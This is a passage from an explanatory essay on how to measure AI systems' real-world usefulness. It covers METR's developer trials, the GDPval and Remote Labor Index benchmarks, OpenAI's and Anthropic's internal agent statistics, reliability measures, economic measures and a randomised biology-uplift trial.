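Some simple arithmetic shows why a high score and modest usefulness can go together. Suppose a task takes a person time *T* by hand. Instructing an AI system and checking its work takes time *c*, the system succeeds with probability *p*, and after a failure the person does the whole task by hand. Then

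average time with AI = *c* + (1 − *p*) × *T*

so the system saves time only if *c* is less than *p* × *T*. For a task that takes two hours by hand, the averages are:

| Success rate | Instructing and checking takes 15 minutes | Instructing and checking takes 90 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 99 minutes | 174 minutes |
| 50% | 75 minutes | 150 minutes |
| 90% | 27 minutes | 102 minutes |

A system that succeeds 30% of the time on work that is quick to check saves slightly more time than one that succeeds 90% of the time on work that is slow to check. The value of each success also matters. Lewis suggests that an autopilot may be useless until it is almost perfect, while a system that makes scientific breakthroughs would be transformative at almost any success rate.

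### Two trials with programmers

METR measured usefulness directly in a randomised trial from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks they planned to do on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, stresses that the developers thought AI was speeding them up; they estimated that it saved them 20% of their time. In the formula, *T* was small because the developers knew the code, and *c* was large because they had to read many suggestions they then rejected.

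In August 2025, METR started a second trial with newer tools, 47 new developers and ten from the first trial. The developers worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero change.

METR considers even these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One developer avoided submitting problems that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. Suppose a developer has one task like that and nine others that take two hours either way. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, or by 47%, but if the developer holds back the long task, the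 trial will show no effect. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part.

Even the time spent on a task became hard to define, because developers who used agents often worked on something else while they waited. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding up developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated a 20% speed-up by deliberately choosing assumptions that favoured AI. Neither trial covers the models of late 2026, so the 19% slowdown, though a real result, is out of date.

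### Benchmarks made from paid work

Other researchers have tried to make the tests more like jobs. For GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI published in September 2025, professionals from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals then compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% that December, and GPT-5.4 reached 83% in March 2026.

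AI did much worse on the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released a month after GDPval. The test consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and game design. Half of the projects took the freelancer more than 11 hours. People judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent in October 2025 met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. That figure is too old to describe current agents, but comparing it with GDPval's 47.6% is still useful because both tests used realistic paid work and models from the same few months.

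Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of work. A GDPval task arrives in one message with all the necessary files, and usually ends in a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Many of the freelance projects required the agent to look at or listen to what it had made, and to deliver several files that fitted together. For the GDPval tasks, someone had already decided what the document was for and collected the material, which is often a large part of the job, so the 83% doesn't mean that GPT-5.4 could do 83% of those 44 jobs.

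### Work that calls for judgement

When METR updated its time horizons in November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues also tested models on work with no answer key. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs but considered none of them useful. METR still rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Presumably a design can meet a minimum standard without being useful. In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

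These results show that models improved at designing evaluations, but they can't show whether that improvement was as fast as the improvement in programming, because the labels rank the work without measuring how far apart the ranks are. People also set the standard, so a model could lose marks on the philosophical arguments for disagreeing with whoever set it, as philosophers often do with each other. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on work like this to remain hard to establish.

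Researchers at OpenAI described their agents' judgement similarly. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), those who pretrained GPT-6 Astra credited people with all of its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited Codex with key insights. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named for both models. Some complained that agents lacked "research taste", but one had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

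### OpenAI's records of its own agents

OpenAI also published estimates of how often its agents complete the tasks that researchers give them. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Rates differed widely between kinds of work, as OpenAI and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* report:

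| Kind of work | Tasks completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code to run finished models | 25% |

(The rows come from two overlapping breakdowns, so they don't add up to a whole.)

OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. For example, if agents consistently succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks, increasing monitoring from 10% to 40% of all tasks, with coding making up the rest, would raise the overall success rate from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents.

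The figures also show how imprecise it is to say that an AI system "can" do a task. In September OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, OpenAI's agents were failing most tasks of four to eight hours. Both statements can be true, because the definition of an intern doesn't include a success rate.

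Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a broad request, under human supervision. Anthropic weights each task by how long it would take a human. The 26% can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%, because leading a task is different from completing it alone and because Claude supplied some of the ratings.

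### Do the benchmark charts overstate ability at work?

Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, argues from company data that the charts are badly misleading. By Naam's estimate, agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI estimate already allows for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Extending METR's trend with capability index scores gives roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, which is 33 and 41 times as long. Naam adds that the gap is growing, because the task length at which agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time rose much more slowly from June to October than forecast.

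Drawing a curve of METR's type through OpenAI's two success rates for each month gives a rough check on this:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% figure for October matches Naam's, although this calculation includes none of Naam's adjustments. That figure had barely changed since March. But the 50% figure grew 2.6-fold in those seven months, doubling about every five months, which is close to the pace on METR's chart. So the same records can suggest rapid or slow progress, depending on the success rate used. Each curve is based on only two points, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of those points, so they are less certain than the 50% figures.

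The size of Naam's gap is also uncertain, because the nine hours is an extrapolation. The longest 80% horizon that Naam cites from METR's own tests is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, rather than 33 times. The two figures may also be based on people who know the code to different degrees. METR's staff were once about ten times as fast as its testers on METR's own code, so if OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who know the code, that alone could account for most of the gap. Naam knows about the tenfold difference but thinks the gap is too large for it to explain.

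Another reply is that a company's records depend on how its staff use the agents. Researchers may give them harder tasks as the models improve, which would hold the success rate down, or learn to avoid tasks that fail, which would raise it. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, point out that use can also lag behind ability because people need time to fit AI into their work, but they also warn that companies sometimes tune models to benchmarks in ways that don't carry over to real applications.

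Naam is right that METR's horizons are too long for real work, since OpenAI itself reports that its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original ones. The claim that real-world progress is slow is less well supported, because nobody held the tasks constant. Agents can also be useful at success rates below 80%. By the formula above, an agent that completes 46% of three-hour tasks saves time as long as instructing it and checking its work takes less than about 1 hour 23 minutes.

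### Reliability as a separate quantity

Anyone who wants to stop checking the work needs much more than 46%, and needs to know what the failures are like. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues proposed measuring reliability separately from average success, in four parts: whether an agent gets the same result each time, whether it copes with small changes in the task or its tools, whether people can predict when it will fail, and how much harm its failures do. They tested 14 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

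Losses from rare failures can outweigh the gains from a very high success rate. Suppose an agent saves a company $20 on each order it processes, but one time in a thousand it makes a mistake that costs $50,000. The average loss from mistakes is $50 an order, so the company loses money on an agent that is right 99.9% of the time. If each mistake cost $500 instead, the agent would save the company nearly $20 an order. A benchmark that marks each attempt as a pass or a fail would give the same score in both cases. This is one reason a new autonomy record may not persuade companies to hand over more work, as Faster, Please! argued in May.

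Reliability isn't a single quantity either. An agent may be consistent because it makes the same mistake every time, and an unpredictable agent may be harmless if somebody can undo everything it does. A buyer still has to decide which of the four parts of reliability matters most for the job.

### Measuring in money

Economic measures avoid some of these problems by measuring results instead of ability. Examples are what customers pay for a system and how much output rises when a company adopts it. In Lewis's terms, they measure almost directly what people care about. Money is also a ratio scale, so it is meaningful to say that one system earns twice as much as another.

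It doesn't follow that the first system is twice as capable. Lewis notes that the greatest footballers earn vastly more than ordinary professionals but don't run ten times faster, perhaps because the winners of a tournament take nearly everything. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* objects that economic value depends on what people want, so a thing's value can change while the thing itself stays the same. The essay cites a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that reportedly counted artificial general intelligence as achieved once OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. Under that definition, a price war could delay the achievement of general intelligence without changing what the systems can do.

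Habit and regulation have similar effects. If the law requires a doctor to sign every prescription, a system that prescribes perfectly will earn little from it. A firm may also keep paying for a mediocre system because its staff are used to it. The price of a task doesn't show how hard it is for AI, either. METR's January note mentions that on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between what a job paid and how often a model succeeded at it.

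OpenAI's figures show how hard it is to measure the value of agents to its researchers. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, but researchers don't pay that bill themselves. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months. And 27 of 28 researchers preferred the company's newest model to a 2024 model plus the help of a mid-career engineer. Such large preferences are good evidence that the agents are useful, but poor evidence of how useful, because the choices were hypothetical and the developers in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether AI was saving them time.

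### Asking a narrower question

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by asking whether a system helps particular people do a particular task, rather than how capable it is. A randomised trial can answer that question without a scale of ability. The researchers choose the system, the users, the task, the time limit and what counts as success, then compare people who have the system with people who don't.

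The research organisation Active Site did this in the summer of 2025 to test whether AI helps novices with laboratory work in biology, a question that matters to governments. It randomly assigned 153 people to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone, and gave them eight weeks to work through tasks that model part of the process of producing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but none of the differences was statistically significant.

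So few participants completed the core tasks that the result offers limited reassurance. The 95% range for AI's effect on the completion rate runs from about 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better, so AI could have nearly doubled the rate without the trial detecting it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, the researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group instead of 77 and 76.

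The trial's result also applies only to the models, users and tasks it tested. A trial like this takes months, and companies released several stronger generations of models in the following year. Anyone deciding whether to release a newer model still has to use ordinary tests to judge whether it has improved too much for the old trial's result to apply.
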